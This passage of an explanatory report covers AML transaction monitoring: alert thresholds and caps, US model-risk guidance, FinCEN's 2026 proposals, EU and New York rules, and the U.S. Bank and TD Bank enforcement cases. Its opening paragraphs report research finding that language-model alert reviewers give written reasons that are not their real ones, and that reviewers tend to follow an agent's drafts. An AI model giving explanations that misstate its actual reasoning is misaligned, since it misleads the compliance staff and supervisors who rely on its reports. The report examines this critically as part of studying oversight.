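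But the written reasons may not be the real ones. To check, Torres and colleagues removed a key piece of evidence the model had cited and ran the model again. If the freight company's payment was the reason for escalating the dentist, the explanation or the recommendation should change once the payment is gone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the language model alone scored 0.39 and the full system 0.76. So even the full system often gave reasons that didn't change as they should when the evidence behind them was removed.

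Reviewers can't easily detect this by reading. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) includes two explanations from a working system that looks for money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts. One lists 97 counterparties in 180 days and transfers to nine countries. The other has no figures, and its reasoning is that a recently opened account "could indicate a sudden increase in account activity". An analyst confirmed both alerts, so an analyst's agreement with an alert is poor evidence that the explanation is good.

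The problem can also occur without a language model. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a template that drafted text for regulatory reports and produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The developers fixed it, but a less obvious version of the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer with a long queue and a well-written draft has little reason to start again from the transactions, and part of the time saved depends on reviewers not doing so. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success increasingly depends on recognizing when not to trust the machine's output.

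If reviewers overrule the agent on only 2% of alerts, the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking, so a bank can't use that rate alone to show that people make the decisions. A better test uses old cases with known outcomes. The bank gives some reviewers a draft that recommends closing an alert and others a draft that recommends escalating the same alert. If both groups mostly follow their drafts, the agent is making the decision, even though a reviewer signs it.

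Banks that share a model could also miss the same launderers. Suppose a launderer uses three banks, and each has a 25% chance of wrongly closing its alert. If their errors are independent, all three miss the launderer less than 2% of the time. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistake at each bank, the figure could approach 25%. Different prompts and data would reduce the overlap. Banks already share some blind spots because they buy the same scenario libraries, but their human reviewers at least have different habits.

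Using several models is one possible remedy. *Human‐supervised LLM triage of pig butchering complaints*, a study of investment-scam reports, ran three models from different companies on the same complaints to extract wallet addresses, websites and losses. The models disagreed on 82 of 264 cases (31%), which went to a person. Extracting a wallet address is much simpler than deciding whether a payment is suspicious, so a bank that tried this on alerts might see even more disagreement and would need enough reviewers to resolve it.

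## What do supervisors ask banks to show about these choices?

A bank that raises a cash threshold from $40,000 to $50,000, or lets an AI agent close alerts, must be able to defend the decision to its supervisor. US supervisors ask the bank to explain what it chose, show that it tested the result, and have someone independent check the work, but they don't prescribe a number or a method. Congress requires independent testing by law, whereas the federal guidance on statistical models is not binding, and since April 2026 it has excluded both the simplest monitoring rules and the newest AI agents.

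### What an examiner looks at

Federal examiners work from the FFIEC manual. If a bank uses automated monitoring, they evaluate its filtering criteria, the rules and profiles of expected activity that determine what the software flags. The bank should base these criteria on its own higher-risk products, customers and locations, and on what is reasonable for each type of account. Management should document its criteria and thresholds or be able to explain them, and should review them periodically to see whether they still work. Examiners also check who can change the settings and whether someone independent has validated the programming.

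At the invented bank, an examiner might start with the scenario that flags cash deposits by small shops. The bank could produce the risk assessment that led it to monitor cash, the data behind the 96th percentile, the results of its tests above and below the line, and the memo in which the BSA officer approved the move to $50,000. A bank without these documents could only explain the threshold in person, which is risky because the person who chose it may have left, and nobody else may know that the real reason was a shortage of reviewers.

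The BSA requires every program to include "an independent audit function to test programs". No rule sets how often banks must test, but FFIEC gives every 12 to 18 months as an example. The tester can be an employee, but not the BSA officer and generally not anyone who reports to the BSA officer. Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, a bank would also have to avoid outside testers with a conflict of interest, such as a firm that developed the bank's policies or controls. A consulting firm that selected a bank's scenarios and calculated its thresholds, as Protiviti did at one regional bank, would have trouble qualifying as that bank's tester.

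A bad threshold can pass an audit. An auditor can confirm that the right person approved the $50,000 figure, and that reviewers looked at 300 unflagged customer-months and found nothing. But a sample of that size could come back clean even if the threshold misses about 500 reportable cases a month, and the auditor will notice this only by doing the calculation. Validation checks whether the evidence supports the figure, and it needs someone with statistical training.

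### What outsiders can learn about examinations

Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much evidence examiners want for a threshold, or whether two examiners would treat the same bank alike. Outsiders can't learn this from enforcement orders either, because agencies don't publish orders about banks whose thresholds their examiners found reasonable.

Some supervisors publish anonymous summaries of what they find. In May 2021, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority wrote to the chief executives of retail banks about common failings in their controls. Some banks had set arbitrary alert thresholds, and others had adopted a vendor's settings without considering whether these suited their own customers and products. The letter shows that supervisors look at how banks chose their thresholds and settings.

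FATF and two of its regional partner bodies released the newest public assessment of the United States at the start of December 2026. They concluded that the country is falling short in combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, according to *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026). *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists corporate transparency and the regulation of professionals outside the financial sector among the weaknesses.

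An investigator reviewing an alert will struggle to decide whether a shell company's payment to a customer has a reasonable explanation if they can't find out who owns the company. Morrison Foerster reports that in August 2026, several months after the assessors' visit, FinCEN issued a final rule under which US companies no longer have to report their owners to the government.

The evaluation is much weaker evidence about thresholds and models. FATF rates countries, so even a harsh rating wouldn't show whether a particular bank had set its alerts badly. FATF's assessors visited in March 2026, a month before US agencies replaced their model guidance and proposed new program rules, so the evaluation covers the older approach to supervision.

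### Which monitoring systems does the 2026 model guidance cover?

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses as well as to detect laundering. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. In 2021, supervisors added a statement on how the guidance related to BSA systems. On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced both documents with a single one, which OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarizes.

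The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". They exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. They also exclude deterministic rule-based software, which always gives the same answer to the same input, unless one of these theories underpins its "design or use". The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI either, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It does cover other kinds of AI, as the consultancy Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

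Applied to the systems that banks use for monitoring, the definition gives these results:

| System | Does the guidance cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario that flags cash above $40,000 a month, a figure a manager picked | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| The same scenario, with a figure from percentiles and sample tests | Unclear | The rule is simple, but staff used statistics to design it |
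| A trained model that scores customers | Yes | It turns data into a statistical estimate |
| An AI agent that reviews alerts | No | The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI |

The tuned scenario is hard to classify. It looks like excluded software because, when it runs, it only adds up a customer's cash, compares the total with $40,000, and produces an alert rather than an estimate. But the bank chose the $40,000 by studying a distribution, and tested it by drawing conclusions about 50,000 customer-months from a sample of 300. Those conclusions depend on statistical theory, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply.

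Taken literally, the distinction has the odd result that the guidance would be more likely to cover a bank that had tested its $40,000 rule than a bank that had guessed the same figure. A sensible bank would treat the tuning analysis as a model, have someone challenge its samples and assumptions, and test the rule itself like any other software.

The UBS case shows that simple software also needs testing. The spreadsheet code that undercounted foreign-currency wires for about two years only added up amounts and compared them with a limit. The guidance would not cover such code at a bank. Excluding it is reasonable as long as someone there still checks the totals, because full model validation would be an expensive way to find an arithmetic error.

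For trained models, the guidance covers development, testing, validation, monitoring and governance, including for products bought from vendors. A validator at a bank that uses AML AI could ask why account closure is the label, what the model misses, and how scores shifted after the last update. A laundering model is harder to validate than a credit model because a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid but rarely learns which customers were laundering money. A validator who only compares the model's scores with past SARs will repeat the mistake described earlier, in which Model 1 appeared to catch 89% of cases but caught 45%.

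A week before the new version of the guidance appeared, FinCEN wrote that it shared some of the industry's concerns that model risk management may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to illicit finance. It does fit poorly, because banks lack reliable outcomes to test their models against. That is also a reason to test more carefully in other ways, such as by checking random samples of customers the model didn't flag.

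#### How much force does the guidance have?

The agencies write that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require them to validate their models every year. Many small banks use scenarios and models from the same vendors as large banks but have fewer statisticians to check them, and they now get less official encouragement to do so.

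A bank that ignores the guidance still has to obey the SAR rule and arrange independent testing. If its model stops flagging customers the bank has reason to suspect, the bank can't defend itself by saying that validation was voluntary. The change mainly affects what an examiner can do before anyone knows whether the model has missed something. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model can no longer criticize the bank just for departing from the guidance and has to connect the weakness to a binding rule.

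Banks have no comparable federal document to follow for AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. Another American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues instead that the agencies left the technology out because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, not because banks can use it without governance.

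The text supports the second reading. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's blog post, points to a footnote in the guidance where the agencies write that a bank's own risk management practices should determine the controls for any tools the guidance doesn't cover. That leaves each bank to decide how many of an agent's closed alerts a person should review and how to test a new version of the underlying language model.

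The agencies also promised to seek public comment on how banks use AI, including generative models and agents. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that this was still a plan in June 2026, and that regulators were looking more closely at banks' AI in the meantime. A request for comment imposes no rules, so any standards for agents that review alerts would come later.

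### When could supervisors act under the proposed program rules?

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would change what a supervisor must find before acting against a bank. It separates *establishing* a program from *maintaining* one. To establish a program, a bank has to design four components: risk-based policies and controls, independent testing, a responsible officer located in the United States, and staff training. To maintain it, the bank has to carry out that design "in all material respects".

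Supervisors could act on any failure to establish a program. Once a bank had properly established one, FinCEN and the supervisors using its authority could take enforcement or major supervisory action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Examiners could still make informal comments. The limit would apply only to banks, including credit unions, and not to broker-dealers such as UBS Financial Services. It would not affect criminal liability.

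Whether the limit applied would therefore depend on how a supervisor classified a gap. The credit union that doesn't monitor cash deposited at its partners' branches could miss the same funnel accounts for two different reasons. If it had joined the shared branching network and never updated its risk assessment, FinCEN could treat its program as no longer properly established, and the limit wouldn't apply. If it had assessed the risk and turned on the right scenario, but technology staff had used the wrong transaction code, the failure would be one of maintenance, and a supervisor would have to show that it was significant or systemic.

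FinCEN gives examples of failures that could be serious enough. A monitoring system might miss "material volumes or types of transactions", or a bank might keep ignoring signs that it had too few resources to carry out its procedures. Banks could learn of such problems from audits, examiners' comments, reports of growing backlogs, or their own staff. A bank that did not respond reasonably to a warning would risk formal action. If the credit union's tellers had reported the wrong code and nobody had corrected it, the credit union would be in a much weaker position.

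FinCEN also writes that it doesn't want "paper programs" that look compliant but detect little. If testing showed that a new type of customer was high risk and the bank kept treating them as low risk, FinCEN would not consider the program reasonably designed. A small bank could base its risk assessment on what its staff know about local customers, without elaborate models, but would have to keep the assessment up to date.

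#### What could an examiner or auditor still object to?

In FinCEN's view, neither examiners nor auditors should substitute their own judgment for the bank's. Auditors would use objective criteria to test whether the program works and whether the bank allocates resources according to its risk assessment. Examiners would also check whether resources match the risk assessment, and whether the bank knew or should have known that it lacked the resources to carry out its program.

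At the invented bank, an auditor who just preferred a threshold of $45,000 to one of $50,000 would have no valid objection. An auditor could object if the bank had raised the threshold for cash-heavy shops because it was four reviewers short, even though its own risk assessment rated those shops as high risk. Cases between these two are harder. For example, an auditor might think that a sample of 300 is too small. The calculation behind that opinion is objective, but the number of missed cases a bank should tolerate is a matter of judgment, and the proposal doesn't specify that number.

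#### What protection would new technology get?

Under the proposal, a bank that experiments responsibly with new technology would face no extra risk of formal action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". FinCEN gives machine learning and generative AI as examples but doesn't require either. FinCEN's director would also consider a bank's effective use of AI when deciding whether to take action against the bank, or when reviewing another agency's plan to do so.

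This would help a bank whose examiner objected to a trained model only because it was new. It would not protect a bank whose agent closed 19 reportable cases a month, since a supervisor could object to the missed cases rather than the technology. But FinCEN doesn't define responsible experimentation, and the model guidance doesn't cover agents. A cautious bank might test the agent on old alerts first, have people review a random sample of the cases it closes, and write down the error rate at which the bank would stop using it.

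#### Who would have the last word on supervision?

Under the April proposal, a supervisor acting on FinCEN's authority would have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice of a major supervisory action, along with the evidence, and consider its views, though FinCEN could not veto the action. The supervisor could shorten the notice period to deal with an unsafe practice.

The Federal Reserve left this step out of its proposal in July. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the Federal Reserve gave no reason but invited comments on adding a similar provision. If both proposals became final as written, FinCEN would formally review planned actions against national banks but not against the state-chartered banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. The same monitoring failure could then lead to different outcomes depending on the bank's charter.

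### Would the proposed rules make monitoring better?

Supporters argue that supervisors have rewarded paperwork over detection. FinCEN quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Representatives French Hill and Warren Davidson argued similarly in a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). They put the industry's compliance costs at $59 billion a year and wrote that fear of enforcement leads banks to produce tens of millions of low-value filings. They also accused regulators of inhibiting AI by discouraging it or by requiring banks to run old and new systems in parallel.

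The complaint about low-value filings is plausible, since a bank is legally safer filing too much than too little. The cost figure is less useful because it covers compliance across the sector, so it can't show how much banks would save by monitoring differently or what they would miss.

The argument about parallel systems is only partly right. A bank that has to run its old rules forever saves little by buying a model, but running both for a period is one of the few ways to find out what the new system no longer catches. When the invented bank switched off its old rules and relied on Model 1, it lost any routine chance of noticing typology B. If a bank ran both systems until a set date and then checked random samples, it would keep most of the savings and still get much of the evidence about what the model misses.

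The main critic inside government is Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who cast the only vote against the Federal Reserve's proposal. In *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026), he objects to an "undefined standard" for enforcement actions and for matters requiring attention, which are formal findings of problems a bank must fix. He worries that the standard may make it harder for the Federal Reserve to establish whether a bank's program complies. The Federal Reserve asks in the proposal whether banks need more clarity on what counts as a significant or systemic failure, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026).

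Barr's objection matters most for small errors that accumulate. A rule that misses five customers a month looks like an isolated defect in any single examination, but over three years it misses 180. Whether this is "systemic" depends on whether a supervisor counts faulty rules or missed customers, and FinCEN's examples don't make clear which to count.

Neither proposal was final as of October 26, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The consultancy K2 Integrity (2026) says FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued it, so a final rule in December 2026 wouldn't apply until December 2027. FinCEN has proposed separate changes to customer due diligence, which FDIC (2026) announced on November 17. Those changes could also affect monitoring, because a bank's idea of normal activity starts with what it knows about the customer.

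### New York's documented scenarios and annual signature

New York's transaction monitoring rule, Part 504, is more specific than the federal rules. It applies to banks that the state charters or licenses, including branches of foreign banks, and to money transmitters and check cashers. These institutions have to document the assumptions and thresholds behind each detection scenario. They also have to test the whole process before and after launch, from data mapping and transaction coding to scenario logic and output, and keep checking whether their scenarios and thresholds are still relevant.

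Part 504 has no exemption for simple software. A New York bank must document a $40,000 cash threshold whether it came from a percentile or a guess, and the required tests should reveal a wrong transaction code. Part 504 is harder to apply to trained models because they have no written scenarios. A bank could reasonably document the label, the features and the cut-off score instead.

By April 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must certify that the program complies. Whoever signs has a reason to ask questions and may be exposed to liability. The certificate is limited as evidence, because a director who signs usually relies on reports from the staff who set the thresholds. If a program needs material improvement, the institution must also document the problem and its plan to fix it, and an examiner may learn more from that record than from the certificate.

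### Which automated decisions need a person in Europe?

The European Union's anti-money laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, will apply directly in every member state from July 10, 2027. A bank will have to report funds of any amount if it knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that they come from crime, with no equivalent of the US minimum of $5,000. The regulation directs the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority to write guidelines on monitoring.

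Article 76 of the regulation lets banks make decisions with AI on certain conditions. A person must meaningfully intervene in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to increase or reduce the checks on them. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a suspicious transaction report.

Closing an alert isn't on that list. A person has to intervene if an agent reviews the dentist's $60,000 and recommends ending the relationship, but the condition doesn't clearly apply if the agent closes the alert and nothing changes for the dentist. So the article protects customers from wrongful suspicion more than it protects the public from missed laundering.

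The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring but doesn't mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. A bank could therefore face much stricter AI rules for a model that scores loan applicants than for one that scores customers for laundering risk, even though a customer with a high laundering score may lose their account.

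### Can a supervisor dictate the method?

Hong Kong's supervisor has pushed banks toward AI. In September 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to study whether they could feasibly use AI to monitor suspicious activity and to submit an implementation plan by the end of March 2025. Even a bank that wanted to keep its fixed scenarios had to at least examine AI. FinCEN encourages new technology but does not require banks to consider it.

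Dutch law requires banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of each customer relationship. The online bank bunq used a newer method, relying partly on general assumptions about how people use a payment account, and on data analysis to find customers who behaved differently. Its supervisor, the Dutch central bank (DNB), considered this inadequate and ordered changes, so bunq went to court.

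On October 18, 2022, the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled largely for bunq on this point. It found that the law sets the result a bank must achieve and leaves it room to choose the method, and that DNB hadn't shown that bunq's method fell short. The tribunal upheld some of DNB's other criticisms, including those about how bunq had checked where certain customers' wealth came from, and it didn't rule that AI was better than asking customers questions.

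The ruling resembles FinCEN's position that examiners shouldn't substitute their judgment for the bank's, but it raises the question of who has to produce the evidence. If a supervisor must show that a monitoring method misses too much, a bank that never samples its unflagged customers has an advantage, because it creates no record of what it missed. Supervisors can avoid this by requiring every bank to test what its system leaves out and judging the bank on the results, without dictating a threshold or a model.

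## What happened when banks fitted monitoring to their budgets?

The invented bank raised its cash threshold because it was four reviewers short, and it expected to lose about 16 reports a month. U.S. Bank and TD Bank, both among the ten largest banks in the United States, made the same kind of trade-off for years. U.S. Bank limited how many alerts its software could raise. TD Bank left most of its transactions out of its monitoring software and repeatedly put off adding new scenarios to hold down costs. At both banks, compliance staff told their managers about the gaps.

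### How an alert cap differs from a threshold

U.S. Bank began using monitoring software called SearchSpace in 2004. The *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York describes two tools that ran on it. Security Blanket gave transactions a monthly score for how unusual they were for the customer. The other tool was a set of 22 rules the bank called Queries. On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, instead of an alert for every score above a chosen level. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing. It also capped alerts from the six Queries that raised the most.

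A threshold fixes the score or amount that triggers an alert, whereas a cap fixes the number of alerts. The invented bank's $50,000 threshold normally produces 1,200 alerts a month. If 1,800 shops deposit more than that in December, the software raises 1,800 alerts, and the extra 600 wait in a queue where managers can see them. With a cap of 1,200, the software flags only the 1,200 largest depositors, so the cut-off becomes whatever the 1,200th shop deposited, perhaps $58,000. A shop that deposits $52,000 every month would then raise an alert in November but not in December, because other shops deposited more.

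Under a cap on alerts, whether anyone reviews a customer depends on how many other customers look more suspicious. In its *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York objects to the bank's caps for this reason. A cap also hides a staff shortage, because the alerts that nobody has time to review never appear in a queue.

The bank's memos usually justified the cuts to Security Blanket by saying that investigators should concentrate on the Queries, which found more suspicious activity. But the bank also restricted the Queries, which undermined that argument.

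Two other practices reduced the number of reviews. Under a "90-day rule", an account that had triggered a Query alert couldn't trigger another for 90 days, even if the first had led to a SAR. For some wire alerts, the bank used a "triage" process that it didn't write down until the OCC asked about it in 2014. In June 2013 the wire report flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

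### What U.S. Bank's own tests found

From 2007, the bank ran below-the-line tests on several Queries. In a December 2009 memo, the bank's AML officer told the chief compliance officer that 17 of the 47 alerts tested had led to SARs. The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.

By November 2011 the results were worse. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) puts the average SAR rate over the previous year at 50%. The employee who ran the tests had reported averages of 30% to 80% for four Queries. Both accounts give rates far above the one at the invented bank, where 2% of the alerts just above the old threshold led to SARs and giving those up was already debatable. At those rates, a U.S. Bank investigator who reviewed ten more alerts like those tested would have filed between three and eight SARs.

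These rates cover only near misses on four rules, not everything the bank skipped. In 2014 a consultant sampled 97 accounts that Security Blanket had scored just too low to flag, and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 21 of them (22%). The later lookbacks, which also covered high-risk customers and Western Union transfers at branches, raised 24,179 alerts and led to 2,121 SARs, or about 9%. Most of what the bank hadn't looked at was therefore not reportable, but the late SARs covered more than $700 million. Each lookback also examined only part of the period when the bank was monitoring too little.

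Members of the bank's tuning committee wanted to lower the thresholds but had no investigators for the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. According to the committee's minutes, the reason was that most of the reportable customers would eventually cross the thresholds and be reviewed anyway. The employee who proposed this rationale admitted that it rested on a small sample, in which fewer than half had crossed. It also did not account for the delay in reviewing those who did. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the main reason, a lack of resources, partly because the OCC could ask to read them.

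### Why nobody removed the caps

Bank documents from as early as 2005 listed the limits as a "risk item" because staffing increasingly determined them. In the December 2009 memo, the AML officer projected 47% more SARs than in 2007, with 15.6% more staff, and described the team as "stretched dangerously thin". The officer asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer, and so sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators. In 2012 it had 32 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

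The OCC's examiner had also warned bank officials repeatedly that fitting the monitoring to the size of the staff would get them into trouble. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave the OCC documents that contained monthly alert targets and results from the below-the-line tests. Officials didn't disclose that the limits came from staffing, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts, and examiners couldn't tell from a figure like 500 alone whether it was based on risk or staffing.

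Still, an examiner who had both the targets and the test results could have asked why so many reportable alerts were going unread. Prosecutors and FinCEN were building a case against the bank, so their documents don't reliably show how hard the OCC pressed it.

The OCC was more successful at spotting that nobody independent had validated SearchSpace. It raised this in 2008 and again in 2010, when it found that the person who had validated the software was also responsible for running it. The bank responded by having the software's manager write later validations and ask a colleague to sign them. The manager assured the colleague that signing was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The manager also wrote that an outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

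New compliance and AML officers arrived in 2012. The former chief compliance officer, who had been promoted but still oversaw the AML program, told them that the OCC knew all about the monitoring practices. In 2013 the same executive removed references to alert caps from a presentation for the chief executive. According to the complaint, the bank began to fix the problem only in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led the bank's chief risk officer to bring in outside lawyers.

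In February 2018 FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, and OCC (2018) announced another penalty of $75 million. The bank's parent, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to forfeit $528 million in a deal that deferred criminal charges. Part of that sum counted toward FinCEN's penalty. FinCEN later fined a former risk officer.

U.S. Bank admitted most of these facts. In the *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018), it accepted responsibility for the conduct described in the prosecutors' statement of facts, including the caps, the invented reason in the minutes and the concealment from the OCC. Some of FinCEN's figures are higher than the ones the bank admitted. For example, FinCEN writes that the 90-day rule suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts on three Queries, while the bank admitted to a consultant's estimate of up to 6,000. Where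 the figures differ, the admitted one is safer to use.

The case doesn't settle whether a bank may consider staffing at all. The FFIEC manual objects only to alert volumes based "solely" on staffing, though a U.S. Bank employee had used that word in a note about the Queries. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered staff-based caps reckless. But U.S. Bank also had years of test results showing what its caps were missing, and it responded by ending the tests. A bank that let staffing influence a threshold but kept measuring what the threshold missed would be in a different position.

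### How TD Bank left out 92% of its transactions

When TD Bank installed its monitoring software in 2008, it used some of the vendor's "off-the-shelf" scenarios without considering whether they suited its products, according to FinCEN's 2024 order. TD didn't run most transactions through any scenario. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD admitted in its October 2024 plea agreement, lists the types of transactions the bank left out, including most checks, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments over the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries payroll deposits and automatic bill payments.

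Between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, TD's software failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion. These made up 92% of the bank's transactions by number but 74% by value, because the unmonitored transactions averaged about $1,250 and the monitored ones roughly $5,000.

The total includes plenty of harmless activity, as the Department of Justice acknowledges, and a bank could reasonably decide not to run a monitoring scenario on every salary payment. But when a regulator noticed the gap, TD replied that it had historically rated ACH payments as low risk, then searched its files and found no risk analysis to support excluding them.

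TD also paused all changes to its scenarios during a software upgrade that began in late 2016. The bank expected to finish the upgrade by October 2017, but it took until December 2019. By then TD was considering a different vendor, so it limited changes again while it chose and prepared the new system, which it began to introduce in August 2024. Employees proposed six new scenarios between 2017 and 2021, but the bank put none of them into use in those years.

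The official accounts disagree slightly about the earlier period. FinCEN says TD added a dozen monitoring scenarios between 2013 and 2015, while the bank admitted adding none from at least 2014 until late 2022. TD also removed at least nine scenarios.

Some of the scenarios that were switched off would have been useful. In 2011 TD turned off its scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. In March 2021 a group that claimed to trade in gold and diamonds began depositing cash in one TD account, eventually more than $122 million. The account never triggered an automated alert, though the missing scenario would have produced about 161 in the first 13 months. The group then moved nearly all the money to its other TD accounts by internal transfer, which the bank didn't monitor either.

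In 2013, a year before FinCEN updated its warning about funnel accounts, TD also retired two scenarios for detecting them because of problems with the data. This too was supposed to be temporary, but an employee later complained that one scenario "sits there idle going on seven or eight years now". Annual cash withdrawals from TD accounts at ATMs in Colombia, where the bank had no branches, rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

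### Why the Zelle scenarios almost never fired

TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, to personal customers in April 2017. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios it had designed for wires. These raised an alert when a personal account received at least $10,000, or sent at least $9,000, within five business days. But Zelle limited a customer to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days.

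To send $9,000 through Zelle within five business days, a customer would have to make payments on at least four separate days, because the daily limit is $2,500. This would use 90% of the $10,000 monthly limit. A customer who sent $2,000 every Monday could reach the monthly limit in a month with five Mondays while sending only $2,000 in any five business days, less than a quarter of the $9,000 threshold.

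Ordinary use was even further below the alert threshold. TD customers made about 300 million Zelle payments between 2017 and 2023, worth over $75 billion, or about $250 each on average. At that size, it would take 36 payments in a week to trigger an alert.

TD expected these scenarios, together with some for business customers, to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. The Department of Justice said they captured activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". That is slightly overstated, because a determined customer could just manage it, and Zelle payments could also push a customer who was sending wires over a threshold. In 2023 TD added Zelle to five more scenarios, with thresholds from $50,000 to $150,000, or five to fifteen times Zelle's monthly limit.

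In August 2020 the bank planned to add Zelle to its existing scenarios for terrorist financing, which look for smaller sums. It dropped the plan when an analysis showed that this would raise too many alerts, and decided to build a separate scenario for Zelle. Staff requested the new scenario in October 2020, and the bank took until November 2021 to analyze the request. Managers then said they had been told not to introduce scenarios without an "exposed risk or regulatory need", and that new scenario development was "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. The Zelle scenario went live in February 2023, when regulators and police were already looking closely at the bank.

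### Who controlled TD's scenarios

TD executives expected every department's budget to stay level from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

The policy limited which changes staff could make. Internal auditors found in 2018 that TD was using an outdated list of high-risk countries in its scenarios. According to FinCEN, managers then approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could therefore remove countries that had become safer but not add those that had become more dangerous. Adding all the missing countries to the ATM scenarios would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%.

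Branch employees could also refer customers to the AML team, but the team was short of staff and often behind. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about a customer they had already reported, unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. The procedure resembled U.S. Bank's 90-day rule, except that it suppressed warnings from employees instead of software. One of the customers it was applied to belonged to a network that moved about $470 million through the bank. Several branch employees took the instruction to mean that the activity was acceptable.

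TD's BSA officer had little control over the monitoring system. The head of AML technology, who oversaw it, reported to the global head of AML at the Canadian parent and had only a secondary "dotted line" reporting relationship to the BSA officer. FinCEN found that scenario development was therefore outside the BSA officer's direct oversight. The BSA officer also needed the global head's approval for the annual budget and every hire.

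FinCEN also faulted the BSA officer. It found no evidence that the officer had ever raised the reporting structure with the boards. The officer also left the approval of scenario changes to a subordinate and generally didn't review the results. The bank had made the officer responsible for detecting suspicious activity but given others the power to decide what the software looked for, and the officer seems to have accepted this.

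### What examiners and auditors had already seen

TD had plenty of warnings, several of them about the same gaps.

| Year | Who raised it | What they found | What TD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | OCC | TD needed a process for adding scenarios as risks changed | Internal auditors found the same gap in 2020 |
| 2015 | OCC | High-risk customers faced the same scenarios as everyone else | Executives twice put the project on hold, partly over cost, and never finished it |
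| 2017 | TD's own coverage assessment | The bank had "no active ACH monitoring" of domestic payments | Later assessments wrongly listed ACH as covered |
| 2018 | OCC | Delays in technology projects lay behind nearly all of TD's open AML problems | The upgrade finished more than a year later |
| 2020 | Internal audit | Many scenario reviews had been open since 2017 | The findings were still open a year later |

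The coverage error came from counting international ACH payments, a small part of the total, as if they were the whole total. Nobody caught the mistake because TD never tested which transactions its software received. Similarly, FinCEN found that when TD's auditors reviewed the AML risk assessment, they checked that controls existed but not whether staff were using them properly.

Examiners also received answers that were accurate but misleading. In July 2021 TD executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. The two wire scenarios did cover Zelle, but TD repeatedly cited them to at least one regulator without describing their thresholds. To see the problem, an examiner would have had to ask for the thresholds and compare them with Zelle's limits. The OCC also heard in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the scenarios for high-risk customers were in development, long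 after executives had shelved them.

U.S. Bank's penalty should have been another warning to TD. In February 2018, the executive who later became TD's BSA officer discussed a case with a TD committee. Judging by its date and details, the case was almost certainly U.S. Bank's. The executive said that for each scenario, "we will do a lot of analysis and work below each threshold". TD had effectively stopped doing that analysis by the start of 2018. From 2018 to 2022, it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

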